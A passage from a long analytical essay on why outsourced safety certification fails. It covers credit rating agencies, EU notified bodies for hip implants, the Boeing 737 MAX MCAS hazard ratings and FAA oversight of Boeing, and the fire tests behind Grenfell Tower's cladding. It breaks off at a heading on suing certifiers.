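Several bodies were willing to take on the implant, and at least one indicated that it would approve the design. The test was unusually direct because the journalists knew what was wrong with the product and had not hidden it. But it was small, and the journalists did not pick the bodies at random, so the results can't show what share of Europe's certifiers would have accepted the hip. Encouraging a prospective client is also easier than signing a final certificate.

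The average certifier's strictness hardly matters, though, when manufacturers can choose their certifier. Any notified body's certificate was valid across the EU, so a manufacturer needed only one lenient body to approve a dangerous implant.

### When reputation restrains a certifier

Certifiers usually answer these criticisms by pointing to their reputation. In June 2007 an analyst at the investment bank Bear Stearns reported S&P's claim that "reputation is more important than revenues". The mass downgrades of mortgage bonds began that summer. Still, there was some evidence for the claim. Becker and Milbourn cite a study by Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison of Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002, which found that concern for reputation outweighed the agencies' conflicts of interest.

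Reputation is a better check on certifiers when their mistakes show up soon. Investors can check a share analyst's predictions within months, but an agency may rate a corporate bond ten or twenty years before it matures. Becker and Milbourn point to research in which competition improved share analysts' work. Analysts also differ from rating agencies because the investors who use their advice indirectly pay for it. Medical implants and buildings are more like bonds, since a fault may take years to show and the certifier can then blame the manufacturer or the installer.

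It also matters whose opinion of a certifier affects its business. Patients seldom know which notified body certified their implant, while the manufacturers who choose the body may prefer one with a reputation for quick, easy approvals. Hospitals or insurers could change this by refusing products approved by certifiers they distrusted, but they would need to see how the products each certifier approved had performed.

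Brumadinho doesn't fit this theory well. The dam collapsed four months after the last declaration of its stability, and TÜV SÜD was blamed at once, yet the prospect of quick, traceable blame had not been enough to deter it from certifying the dam. Perhaps the engineers thought a collapse so unlikely in any given year that even the threat of enormous damage to the company had little influence on them. Also, the Brazilian office earned the fees, while the whole group's reputation was at risk.

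Penalties do not seem to have made up for a weak reputation. S&P and Moody's reached large settlements with the US government over their mortgage-era ratings and renewed their promises of impartiality, but Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the agencies then became more willing to impose expensive downgrades. The agencies' reluctance stayed largely stable from 2001 to 2016. American agencies had also won most lawsuits against them, so being exposed cost them less than it might have.

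Reputation should restrain certifiers most when they have many small clients, their mistakes come to light within a year or two, and the people at risk can choose products by certifier. Household appliances may come close to meeting these conditions, but dams and most implants do not.

### Would accreditation or another payer help?

Accreditation is supposed to catch certifiers that reputation fails to restrain. Companies can choose among certifiers, but each EU country has a single national accreditation body, so certifiers can't easily shop for a lenient one. The certifier still pays for the assessment, however, and an accreditation body that mainly examines procedures and staff qualifications may find no fault with a certifier that becomes lenient under pressure. The notified bodies that the journalists approached in 2012 all had official designations. To detect leniency, an accreditor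 would have to re-examine some of the certified products or test the certifier with a bad application, as the journalists did.

The last argument for letting companies pay their certifiers is that someone has to pay, and every payer has interests. The history of credit ratings supports this. Agencies used to charge investors, but a subscriber could pass a rating on, and the switch to charging issuers in the early 1970s coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying. Investors are not neutral either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research in which people acting as raters tended to favour their paying clients' investments. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the rating.

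This is a good argument against expecting a payer with no interests, but it doesn't justify letting the client choose the certifier and pay according to the verdict. Bolton and colleagues consider an arrangement in which an issuer must buy ratings from both agencies, whatever they conclude. The issuer still pays, but it can't reward a favourable rating or suppress a bad one, and in the model both agencies then tell the truth. An experiment in Gujarat, India, used a similar arrangement for pollution auditors, who were assigned at random and paid from a common fund.

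A guaranteed fee creates a different problem, because in the same model an agency that is paid regardless of the result has no financial reason to spend money finding out whether the investment is sound. It can guess, honestly and without favouring anyone. Bolton and colleagues therefore want a regulator to check the quality of the agencies' methods as well, and the regulator would have to understand those methods to do so.

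## Hazards rated too low and standards that test for the wrong thing

Changing who pays the certifier would not help if someone has underestimated how bad a failure would be, or if the required test does not detect the danger. The 737 MAX is the best-documented example, because aviation engineers formally rate the severity of each possible failure, and that rating determines how much evidence of safety they must produce.

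### From minor to catastrophic

Early in a design, the manufacturer's engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment. For each function of the aircraft, they ask what would happen if it failed or operated when it shouldn't, and rate the effect. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's account of the first MAX crash, describes four ratings, each with a maximum probability per flight hour.

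| Rating | Effect of the failure | Highest allowed probability per flight hour | Failures allowed in 10 million flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded or distressed to perform tasks reliably | 1 in 10 million | 1 |
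| Catastrophic | No continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion | 0.01 |

The rating also affects how engineers look for faults. For a hazardous or catastrophic failure, they work up from each component to see how its failure would affect the aircraft. They also draw a fault tree, which works down from the dangerous event to every combination of faults that could cause it. They don't have to do either for a major failure, so if they underrate a failure as major, they can skip the analyses most likely to reveal the mistake.

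### MCAS and its single sensor

The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was high. If this angle gets too high, the wing stalls. Boeing added MCAS to meet handling rules and to make the MAX fly like its predecessor. When the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

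The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight.

MCAS also became more powerful during development. Boeing originally limited it to moving the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after low-speed flight tests near the stall, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds. The stabiliser could move only 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two uncorrected activations could move it to that limit. According to KNKT, manufacturers often adjust control software during flight tests because it is hard to predict how an aircraft will behave near a stall.

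In 2012, Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as major, and it kept that rating. It reasoned that the failure was most serious at high speed, where the limit had hardly changed. KNKT reports in one place that pilots tried the larger movement in a simulator and rated it minor, but in others that no simulator test reached 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found no documented safety analysis of the software after Boeing extended it to low speeds.

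Boeing did rate an unwanted activation as hazardous in rarer conditions, such as very tight turns. But it multiplied the probability of the failure by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in such conditions. The failure could then be as likely as 1 in 10,000 and still meet the limit of 1 in 10 million. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that this was not standard practice and that the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests.

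The available failure data don't settle whether a single sensor would have been acceptable if Boeing had used a higher rating in normal flight. KNKT estimated that the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours by the first crash, with two sensors on each aircraft, and that one sensor had failed. That is one failure in a million sensor-hours, which is rare enough for a major failure but ten times too frequent for a hazardous one. However, an estimate based on one failure is very uncertain. Over 17 years and 240 million flight hours, the whole 737 fleet had 25 recorded stall warnings around take-off, mostly caused by faulty sensors. That is about one per 10 million flight hours, almost exactly the hazardous limit, but it leaves out faults at other stages of flight.

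So the probability limit alone might not have ruled out relying on a single sensor unless Boeing had rated the failure catastrophic. But a hazardous rating would still have required the detailed analyses, which KNKT thinks could have shown that the sensor was a single point of failure.

### Four seconds to react

Boeing considered an unwanted activation manageable because it expected pilots to correct it. They would notice the nose dropping or the trim wheel turning beside them, pull back on the control column, and then trim the aircraft, using electric switches on the column to return the stabiliser to its proper position. If the stabiliser kept moving, they could cut off its electric motor with another pair of switches. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigators, says these assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

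The guidance commonly allowed one second for a pilot to recognise a failure and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. Without interruption, MCAS would take just over nine seconds to move it 2.5 degrees.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting these reaction times. The times came from instructions for test pilots, who had to wait three seconds before correcting a fault to allow for a slower response. The three-second figure dates back at least to the 1960s, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Manufacturers apparently came to treat this delay as a prediction of how quickly airline pilots would respond. But a test pilot knows which fault is coming and what to do about it, unlike an airline pilot, who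 isn't expecting one on an ordinary flight.

On the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, the captain pulled back on the column within two seconds of MCAS first activating. On earlier 737s, this would have stopped the stabiliser from moving further nose-down, but Boeing had disabled that feature while MCAS was operating. MCAS continued for ten seconds before he used the electric trim. He reacted as quickly as Boeing had assumed a pilot would, but with a different action.

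A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor the evening before and landed safely. They took 3 minutes and 40 seconds, 55 times the four seconds in the guidance, to find the solution and switch off the stabiliser's motor. MCAS activated 12 times in that period, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped by warning them that the aircraft was diving. Neither crew's manuals contained any information about MCAS.

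### Repeated activations and simultaneous alerts

MCAS reset whenever a pilot used the electric trim, and it activated again five seconds later if the sensor still reported a high angle. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed this during development and decided that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the pilot would fully correct each one.

That conclusion holds only if the pilot fully reverses each MCAS movement, so that the stabiliser returns to its starting position before the next one. If MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot moves it back only 2 degrees, the error grows by half a degree with each activation. After eight activations, the stabiliser is 4 degrees out of position, close to its limit.

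Something similar happened on the Lion Air flight. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the captain corrected it well enough to keep control. He then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. The force needed on the column eventually reached 103 pounds, above the 75-pound limit that regulations set for short periods, and the crew could no longer hold the nose up.

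The faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake, warning of a stall that wasn't happening, and set off alerts that speed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The pilots of the Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed in March 2019 had similar alerts, and HeraldNet reports that they would also have heard a loud recorded warning, "Don't sink".

Boeing's simulator tests did not include these alerts. Boeing imitated an unwanted activation by moving the stabiliser directly, because it wanted to see how pilots handled the movement whatever its cause. The pilots in the simulator therefore had one fairly clear problem to solve. Dana Schulze, the NTSB's director of aviation safety, said that the combination the Ethiopian crew faced "never got evaluated in the simulator".

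Another Boeing analysis was supposed to examine how failures combine, but for these sensors it considered only the worst case, in which one fails completely and the other gives a false reading. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing did not update this analysis when it added MCAS, because the analysis already treated the worst case as catastrophic. Boeing had calculated that this double failure was rare enough to be acceptable. A false reading from one sensor alone was much more likely, and once MCAS was added, it could also bring down the aircraft.

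After the Lion Air crash, the FAA told pilots how to recognise the problem and instructed them to switch off the stabiliser's motor. The Ethiopian crew apparently did so, but the stabiliser was already out of position and they had to keep pulling on the column. Flight data suggest that the motor was on again about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. With the motor off, pilots must turn a wheel by hand to move the stabiliser, which gets harder as the aircraft goes faster. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the force needed to turn the wheel, so it could not show how hard the backup procedure might be.

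### Fire tests that measured the surface

The fire rating for cladding in England shows how a test can be accurate and still measure the wrong property. Before the Grenfell Tower fire, the government's guidance was that the outer surface of walls more than 18 metres above ground should meet either the British Class 0 standard or European Class B.

Class 0 usually depended on two small laboratory tests. In one, technicians heated an upright specimen and measured how far flames spread along its surface. In the other, they put a piece no more than 225 millimetres square in a furnace and measured how much heat it added. These are reasonable ways to test a painted board or a wall lining, but when the specimen is a panel like Arconic's, the flame mainly meets the aluminium and not the plastic core. On a building, fire can reach the plastic through joints and cut edges, melt it and climb from one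 panel to the next.

A laboratory could therefore run both tests properly and report truthfully that a very dangerous panel met Class 0. This could have happened even if Arconic had disclosed every test result.

The government later argued that another passage in the guidance, which restricted combustible "filler material", had covered the plastic core. Many people in the industry had not read it that way. Some had also assumed that a Class 0 product would hardly burn, although the rating described little more than the behaviour of the product's surface.

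Laboratories could run a more realistic test by building a section of the complete wall several storeys high, with its insulation, cavities and joints, and lighting a fire at the bottom. But this test was an optional alternative to following the guidance on each material. It was also far more expensive, and its result applied only to the combination of materials tested. In 2018 the government banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new residential buildings above 18 metres, which largely removed the need to predict how such a wall would burn.

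### Approved because it resembled an older product

Some products pass with little new testing because they resemble something already on the market. In the United States, a manufacturer can often get a medical device cleared by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, usually without a clinical trial. DePuy's ASR XL hip, in which a metal ball turns in a metal cup, reached American patients this way. It belonged to the same family as the recalled implant that British journalists later imitated to test Europe's notified bodies.

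The older device may itself have been cleared because it resembled a still older one. In a 2013 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Brent Ardaugh and two colleagues traced the ASR XL's ancestry back more than five decades, through 95 devices. The earliest included metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because too many failed. The 2010 recall followed British data showing that about one in eight patients with the ASR XL needed repeat surgery within five years.

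Small differences can add up along such a chain. Suppose a regulator accepts a new hip if it sheds no more than 5 per cent more metal than the previous one. After 15 such steps, a hip could shed twice as much metal as the original, even if every comparison was accurate. A new device can also combine the cup from one earlier hip with the ball from another, a pairing that no patient has ever had.

There is a good case for the method when a change is small. Repeating a long trial for a slightly different screw would delay a useful product and expose patients to an experiment from which doctors would learn almost nothing. Years of use of the old version also provide evidence. But that evidence applies to the new version only if the differences don't affect safety, and someone has to judge this without the trial.

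The FAA used a similar method for the 737 MAX. It approved the aircraft as an amendment to a certificate first issued in 1967, and according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the MAX was the twelfth derivative of the original model. Under the rule for changed aircraft, Boeing had to reassess the parts it had changed and any others those changes affected. The rule did not require Boeing to reassess the angle-of-attack sensors, which were unchanged and unaffected by MCAS, even though they affected how MCAS worked. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA also examine anything that could affect a change. It concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, which dealt well with separate changes but poorly with their combined effect.

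### Three faults with different remedies

These cases involve three kinds of mistake, which can occur together but need different remedies.

| Fault | 737 MAX | Cladding panels | Metal-on-metal hips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity rated too low | Unwanted activation of MCAS rated major | Panels treated mainly as surfaces, not as fuel | High-risk devices allowed through a route meant for lower risks |
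| Wrong assumption about users | Pilots would fully correct each activation within seconds | Designers would understand that Class 0 described the surface | Surgeons would place the cup at a suitable angle |
| Test unlike real use | No simultaneous alerts in the simulator | Small specimens without a building's joints and cavities | Laboratory tests with the parts well aligned |

A severity rating is a judgement, so the obvious check is to have someone outside the design team repeat it, particularly after the design changes. At Boeing, the teams designing each system also assessed its safety, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review could not establish whether the company had an independent safety group to coordinate this work. US regulators had long put metal-on-metal hips in the highest risk class but still allowed them to use the similarity route. They closed that route to the hips in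 2016.

A second person rating a hazard's severity may share the first person's false beliefs about users, so the certifier has to watch ordinary users. For an aircraft, this means putting airline pilots of varying experience in a simulator without telling them which fault to expect, and counting how many respond correctly. If some don't, better training may help, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review recommends that designers remove the hazard before relying on pilots. For example, MCAS's designers could have made it compare both sensors.

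An unrepresentative test has to be replaced with a better one, which can be the most expensive remedy. A realistic test has to cover a range of conditions. With hip implants, for example, engineers can keep the cup at a favourable angle through millions of steps in a laboratory machine, but surgeons cannot place every cup so precisely. If the cup is too steep, the ball presses on the rim and wears away more metal.

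An honest, well-informed certifier might still have missed the danger in the MAX, though more openness from Boeing would have improved the chances of finding it. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with FAA rules. Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the rules must be flawed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review was less certain that the aircraft complied in every respect. It also believed that if the FAA's specialists had known all the details of MCAS, they would probably have asked for a separate study, which would probably have found that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' controls. But the specialists would still have been working from FAA guidance that gave pilots four seconds to respond.

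### Were the errors visible only in hindsight?

Engineers make thousands of assumptions about every aircraft, and investigators look hardest at the ones involved in a crash. The assumption about reaction times had worked for a long time, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review acknowledges that the existing standards had served the industry well for decades. It would be unfair to expect Boeing to have predicted the exact sequence of events on the two flights.

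But people had warned about the general problem long before. According to the NTSB, an FAA team reported in 1996 that secondary alerts could make it hard for crews to identify the main failure. In 2002 a joint study by the FAA and industry found no method for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design, and called for better ways to check assumptions about how pilots would respond. Investigators of the 2009 Air France crash in the Atlantic concluded that a succession of failure messages had not helped the crew diagnose the problem. A NASA study published in 2013 found that airline pilots took much longer to respond to abnormal events than the guidance suggested, even when they expected the events.

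None of these warnings identified MCAS. Such warnings are easy to find after a disaster, and regulators also receive many that come to nothing. It is fairer to ask whether someone could have acted on the warning at a reasonable cost without knowing that a disaster was coming.

Boeing could probably have found the MAX hazard through testing. It knew that angle-of-attack sensors sometimes failed, and it had a simulator and pilots. It could have fed a false sensor reading into the simulator and let all the resulting alerts sound. It also had a more specific warning from its own tests. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes a simulator scenario in which a Boeing test pilot took about ten seconds to respond to MCAS and considered the result "catastrophic".

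The British government had even better evidence about cladding. After a fatal fire spread up a block of flats in Scotland in 1999, a parliamentary committee said that small tests were not enough to judge cladding and recommended testing whole walls. In 2001 the government paid for large-scale tests, in which panels with a polyethylene core burned violently despite meeting Class 0. It did not publish the results, and Class 0 was still in the guidance when Grenfell Tower burned 16 years later.

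The hindsight defence is stronger for the hip implants. Surgeons knew that earlier metal-on-metal designs had failed, but engineers had reason to think that better manufacturing had solved the problem. A two-year trial might not have revealed a failure rate that became clear only after five years. Patient registries were a cheaper way to detect such failures, and by 2007, three years before the worldwide recall, Australia's registry showed an unusually high rate of repeat surgery with the ASR.

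## Regulators without the staff or expertise to supervise certifiers

A regulator that delegates certification still has to supervise whoever does it. It must decide which questions are too new or too dangerous to delegate, and check enough of the certifier's work to notice bad decisions. If the certifier's staff work for the manufacturer, the regulator has to protect them from pressure by their managers. It must also be able to take the work back, or a careless certifier has little to fear. The FAA struggled with all of these tasks when supervising Boeing.

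### Twenty-four engineers and 1,500 Boeing staff

The FAA has a separate office near Seattle to oversee Boeing. A 2019 count by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found 45 employees there. Of these, 24 were engineers, only six of them senior. Boeing's ODA unit had about 1,500 members, or more than 60 for each FAA engineer. If each FAA engineer had spent 800 hours a year on oversight, roughly half their working time, each unit member would have received about 13 hours.

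This ratio makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because the FAA is supposed to supervise the unit's procedures, not repeat every member's work. But the FAA engineers who supervised the unit also handled the certification work that the agency had kept. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing airliner programme, and some were new and had little airworthiness experience.

An office this short of staff has reason to delegate more as deadlines approach, and the FAA did so on the 737 MAX. It at first kept the safety documents covering MCAS, then delegated them to Boeing's unit. It also let the unit accept about 40 per cent of the project's certification plans, and later more. These plans set out how the manufacturer will prove that its design complies, so Boeing employees were approving the method of proof as well as the results. The Joint Authorities Technical Review saw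 no sign that the FAA commonly did this with other manufacturers, though it had not examined them exhaustively.

It can be sensible for a regulator to delegate more during a project, since some questions become routine once engineers have settled the design. But the regulator has to reconsider that delegation if the design later changes as much as MCAS did. A 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

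### Nine people out of nearly 400

The Department of Transportation's inspector general had criticised the FAA's supervision of delegated organisations well before the crashes. The 2015 report *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* describes an inspector who was responsible for nearly 400 delegated manufacturing staff but reviewed the work of nine in a year, partly for lack of resources and travel money. The auditors' statistician thought an adequate sample would have been almost 60.

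Suppose that 20 of 400 people are doing unacceptable work, and that the inspector always recognises such work when reviewing it. A random sample of nine people has a 37 per cent chance of including at least one of the 20, while a sample of 60 has a 96 per cent chance.

Across the six oversight teams that the auditors studied, 44 per cent of engineers and inspectors had not completed the minimum number of inspections. This was partly because teams thought one inspection per technical specialty was enough, when the rule required one per person. The FAA had also left the Boeing office, its largest, out of its model for predicting staffing needs, so it didn't know whether the 40 or so people there were enough.

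About half of 123 inspection findings at five companies were minor matters such as paperwork errors. One company had used its marketing name instead of its official name on a technical document. Another had left informal notes in a project folder, which took the company and the FAA more than a year to resolve. The Department of Transportation OIG blamed poor guidance and a lack of tools for identifying risk. A shortage of expertise may also have contributed, since it takes more engineering experience to notice what is missing from a fault tree than to spot a wrong name on a form.

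More inspections did not solve the problem. According to the Department of Transportation OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), the FAA carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, when its policy required only 54. But inspectors chose what to examine partly from their own experience and seldom visited outside the weekday first shift. They did not ask for Boeing's data on which areas and shifts produced the most rework. The FAA also lacked a full record of which manufacturing processes it had audited. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a two-month-old 737 MAX in flight. A photograph from the factory showed the panel closed with bolts missing in three places.

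### Pressure on the people who sign

In November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the MAX, Boeing surveyed the employees who acted for the agency. Of those who responded, 39 per cent perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Because the question covered potential pressure, the 39 per cent may include mild cases as well as serious ones. Two senior managers on the MAX programme knew about the survey but told staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that they did not consider undue pressure a significant issue.

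Before the ODA, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who regularly spoke to a contact at the agency. Under the ODA, Boeing appointed them, and its managers and advisers passed their questions to the FAA. The FAA office was small and understandably wanted fewer separate enquiries, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the new arrangement prevented engineers from raising concerns freely. In 2017, a member of the ODA unit failed to tell the FAA that a cockpit alert about disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft, and Boeing continued to deliver them.

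The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 required the FAA to limit companies' interference with delegated staff and created an expert panel to examine the system, but complaints continued. American Machinist's *FAA Renews Concern for Boeing’s Safety Oversight* reports that in 2021 the FAA questioned 32 of the roughly 1,400 members of Boeing's delegated unit. Of these, 35 per cent (about 11 people) described an environment that did not support independence, though the group was too small for a reliable percentage. Stars and Stripes (2021) quotes the FAA as concluding that Boeing's culture "appears to hamper" open communication with the agency. According to AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight*, the expert panel later found that unit members feared retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the unit's management by then, but the panel thought retaliation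 was still possible.

Such conflicts also existed outside Boeing. The Senate Commerce Committee heard from an engineer who had to both prepare General Electric engines for official tests and run those tests on the FAA's behalf.

Employees can report pressure, but the FAA has dealt with their reports slowly. The Department of Transportation OIG examined 34 such allegations at Boeing. At first, Boeing took almost six months on average to pass them to the FAA. From June 2023 it passed them on within a week, but left out details that the FAA needed to judge them. The FAA had closed only 14 of the 34, after an average of 335 days, so the process gives little protection to an employee under pressure to sign within days.

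### Taking work back from Boeing

The FAA can dismiss individual designees but rarely does. In one case cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA refused to renew an engineer's appointment more than three years after its first concerns about the engineer. The agency has also been cautious with Boeing. Under a 2015 settlement of several enforcement cases, the company paid $12 million and risked a further $24 million if it broke the terms. The Washington Post reported in June 2019 that Boeing had missed some of its obligations, but the FAA had not demanded the extra money.

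The FAA took stronger action after the second MAX crash. In November 2019, it stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft, and in February 2022 it did the same for the 787. These certificates confirm that a finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Boeing's unit kept its other work, including engineering tasks. The change helped because FAA inspectors set their own schedule, whereas Boeing could previously present an aircraft to its own employees without notice, leaving them little time before delivery.

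The agency then had no clear test for deciding when to give the work back. In August 2023, FAA managers asked to return it because they thought quality was improving. The Department of Transportation OIG analysed the managers' own data and found that the average number of problems per MAX inspection had risen by nearly three since December 2020. Inspectors may have become more thorough, but the data did not support the managers' claim. The managers were also unaware of the open investigations into undue pressure. Senior officials had not yet approved the request when the panel blew out in January 2024.

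From September 2025, FAA inspectors and Boeing's unit took weekly turns at the final checks. They reached similar findings, and in July 2026 the agency announced that Boeing could again certify all its MAX and 787 aircraft (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The comparison is evidence that the unit could do the job. But the unit's members knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors, and both groups could have missed the same defects. To find out whether the unit stays as strict, the FAA would have to keep repeating some of the unit's inspections.

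### National authorities and their notified bodies

In the EU, a national authority may supervise only one or two notified bodies, so it has little to compare them with. It may also hesitate to close a notified body that is a local business, even though patients in every member state depend on its certificates.

After the PIP scandal, the European Commission acknowledged large differences in how countries designated and monitored notified bodies, and in how thoroughly the bodies assessed devices. It first asked each country to re-examine the bodies it had designated. The Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014) reports that by the end of 2012 nearly all countries with notified bodies for high-risk devices had confirmed the designations, though at least eight had ordered corrections or restrictions.

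From February 2013, experts from other countries and the Commission joined the national authorities in assessing certifiers. By May 2014 they had assessed certifiers in 22 of the 23 countries that had any, including three outside the EU. Every assessment found between five and 20 failures to meet the requirements. In about half of the countries, between one and six of these were major. The most common problems were weak evidence that staff were qualified, superficial reviews of manufacturers' clinical evidence, and poor sampling of technical files for medium-risk devices.

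The authorities suspended some bodies or limited what they could certify, and sometimes made them reassess every certificate they had issued. One body lost its designation completely. Several others stopped work in 2013 before anyone had announced a joint assessment of them. Clinica (2013) named five bodies affected by the first round. The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from about 80 in 2012 to fewer than 60 by 2018, though mergers and commercial decisions caused some of this decline.

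The joint assessments are good evidence that national supervision had been too lenient, since outsiders found serious faults soon after the authorities had confirmed most designations. They don't show how many unsafe devices the bodies had certified, because the assessors examined how the bodies worked and did not retest the products. The assessors also found weaknesses in some of the authorities, and at least one government quickly gave its authority more capacity and expertise.

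Since autumn 2013, countries have needed a joint assessment before designating or redesignating a notified body for medical devices. One of the first five assessments under this rule led to the rejection of a new applicant.

### The supervisors behind the Grenfell certificate

The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) assesses British certifiers, including the BBA, which certified Arconic's panels. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that UKAS's assessments lacked rigour, that it did not always follow up the failings it identified, and that it relied too heavily on the candour and cooperation of the organisations it was assessing. The BBA had made much the same mistake with Arconic. Supervising certifiers adds little if the accreditor trusts what the certifier says and the certifier trusts what the manufacturer says.

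The Inquiry also criticised the government department responsible for building regulations as complacent and poorly run. The department had relied heavily on one official for its fire-safety guidance, without supervising him properly. Ministers' enthusiasm for deregulation had made it harder to get attention for safety matters. The department had left Class 0 in the guidance, and UKAS could not have corrected this because accreditors check whether a certifier follows the applicable standards.

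### Does delegation erode expertise?

Engineers learn to judge designs by working on them. If a regulator delegates most of this work, the company's engineers get the practice instead. When the regulator's experienced staff retire, their successors have examined fewer designs and are less able to question the company, which becomes another reason to delegate. Eventually, the regulator may be unable to tell whether its delegate is competent.

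The Joint Authorities Technical Review suggested that FAA engineers reviewing the 737 MAX may have lacked the technical insight to assess compliance "due to lack of involvement". The British government took a more drastic step in 1997, when it privatised the Building Research Establishment, its own centre of expertise on fire. The government continued to buy advice from it, but the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that officials sometimes cut its investigations short.

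Paying less than industry can make the loss worse. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan* for 2026 describes strong competition with industry for specialists. The agency offers some new inspectors a $25,000 bonus for staying three years, which suggests a pay gap but doesn't show how large it is. In fiscal year 2025 it lost 424 safety inspectors and hired 338, though some of those who left will have retired rather than moved to better-paid jobs.

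Officials who hope to work in industry might also go easy on a future employer. Ali Bahrami, a senior FAA manager, co-chaired a 2012 committee with a Boeing ODA adviser, and the committee recommended expanding the ODA programme. He joined the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, in 2013 and returned in 2017 to lead the FAA's safety organisation. His career doesn't show that he made any biased decision, and larger studies of other agencies have had mixed results. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later left for private firms had generally enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skills. The exceptions included some who joined firms that defended clients against the commission.

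A regulator can replace lost expertise by hiring people who learned their trade in industry, if it can afford them. The average recruit to the FAA's safety organisation is 46, and its inspectors and engineers need substantial experience to qualify. The agency planned to hire 90 engineers in fiscal year 2026, up from 60 the year before, and expects to lose an average of 66 a year over the next decade.

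The evidence that delegation eroded FAA engineers' skills is weaker than the evidence of understaffing, because no one seems to have measured those skills before and after the ODA. An overworked expert can miss as much as an inexperienced engineer. Expertise also achieves little if managers ignore it, as they did over the MAX's rudder cables. In a survey of FAA safety staff quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 56 per cent of respondents in aircraft certification thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. One compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the staff responded, though, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so.

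If the trap is real, a regulator can't avoid it by keeping only the hardest questions for itself, because its engineers also need ordinary projects to learn on. The FAA could certify a few routine designs itself each year. This would cost more than delegating them, but it would give FAA staff something to compare Boeing's work with.

### Fewer certifiers and longer queues

Certifiers and manufacturers, by contrast, complain that strict supervision can keep good products off the market. In 2017 the EU adopted a tougher regulation on medical devices, which applied from May 2021. Existing notified bodies had to apply for designation again and pass a joint assessment. Manufacturers had to get new certificates for devices already on sale, often with more clinical evidence.

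By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new regulation and issued 1,990 certificates. They expected to have issued about 7,000 by May 2024, but more than 21,000 old certificates were due to expire between January 2023 and May 2024. The Commission gave these figures when it asked for more time. In March 2023, the EU conditionally extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others. Doctors had warned that hospitals might lose specialised products, such as catheters for newborns with heart defects, because their makers earned too little from them to pay for recertification.

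The figures show that the transition went badly, but not that the supervision of notified bodies was too strict. The regulation also demanded more evidence from manufacturers and brought more kinds of device under outside assessment. Many manufacturers applied late or sent incomplete files. Regulators might have avoided much of the queue by introducing the rules more slowly, without accepting weaker certifiers. Still, patients can be harmed when a device is unavailable as well as when it is faulty, and regulators hear much less about harm from unavailable devices.

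A shortage of certifiers also makes it harder to punish those that remain. Team-NB (2013), an association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned that removing a body's designation could invalidate many certificates at once and disrupt patients' care. The association was defending its members, but the danger is real. If a large notified body loses its designation while its competitors have waiting lists of a year or more, its clients can't quickly switch to another. The authority needs a way, prepared in advance, to keep safe devices on sale while another body reviews them. Otherwise it may leave a bad certifier in place because it can't replace it.

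## When injured people can sue a certifier

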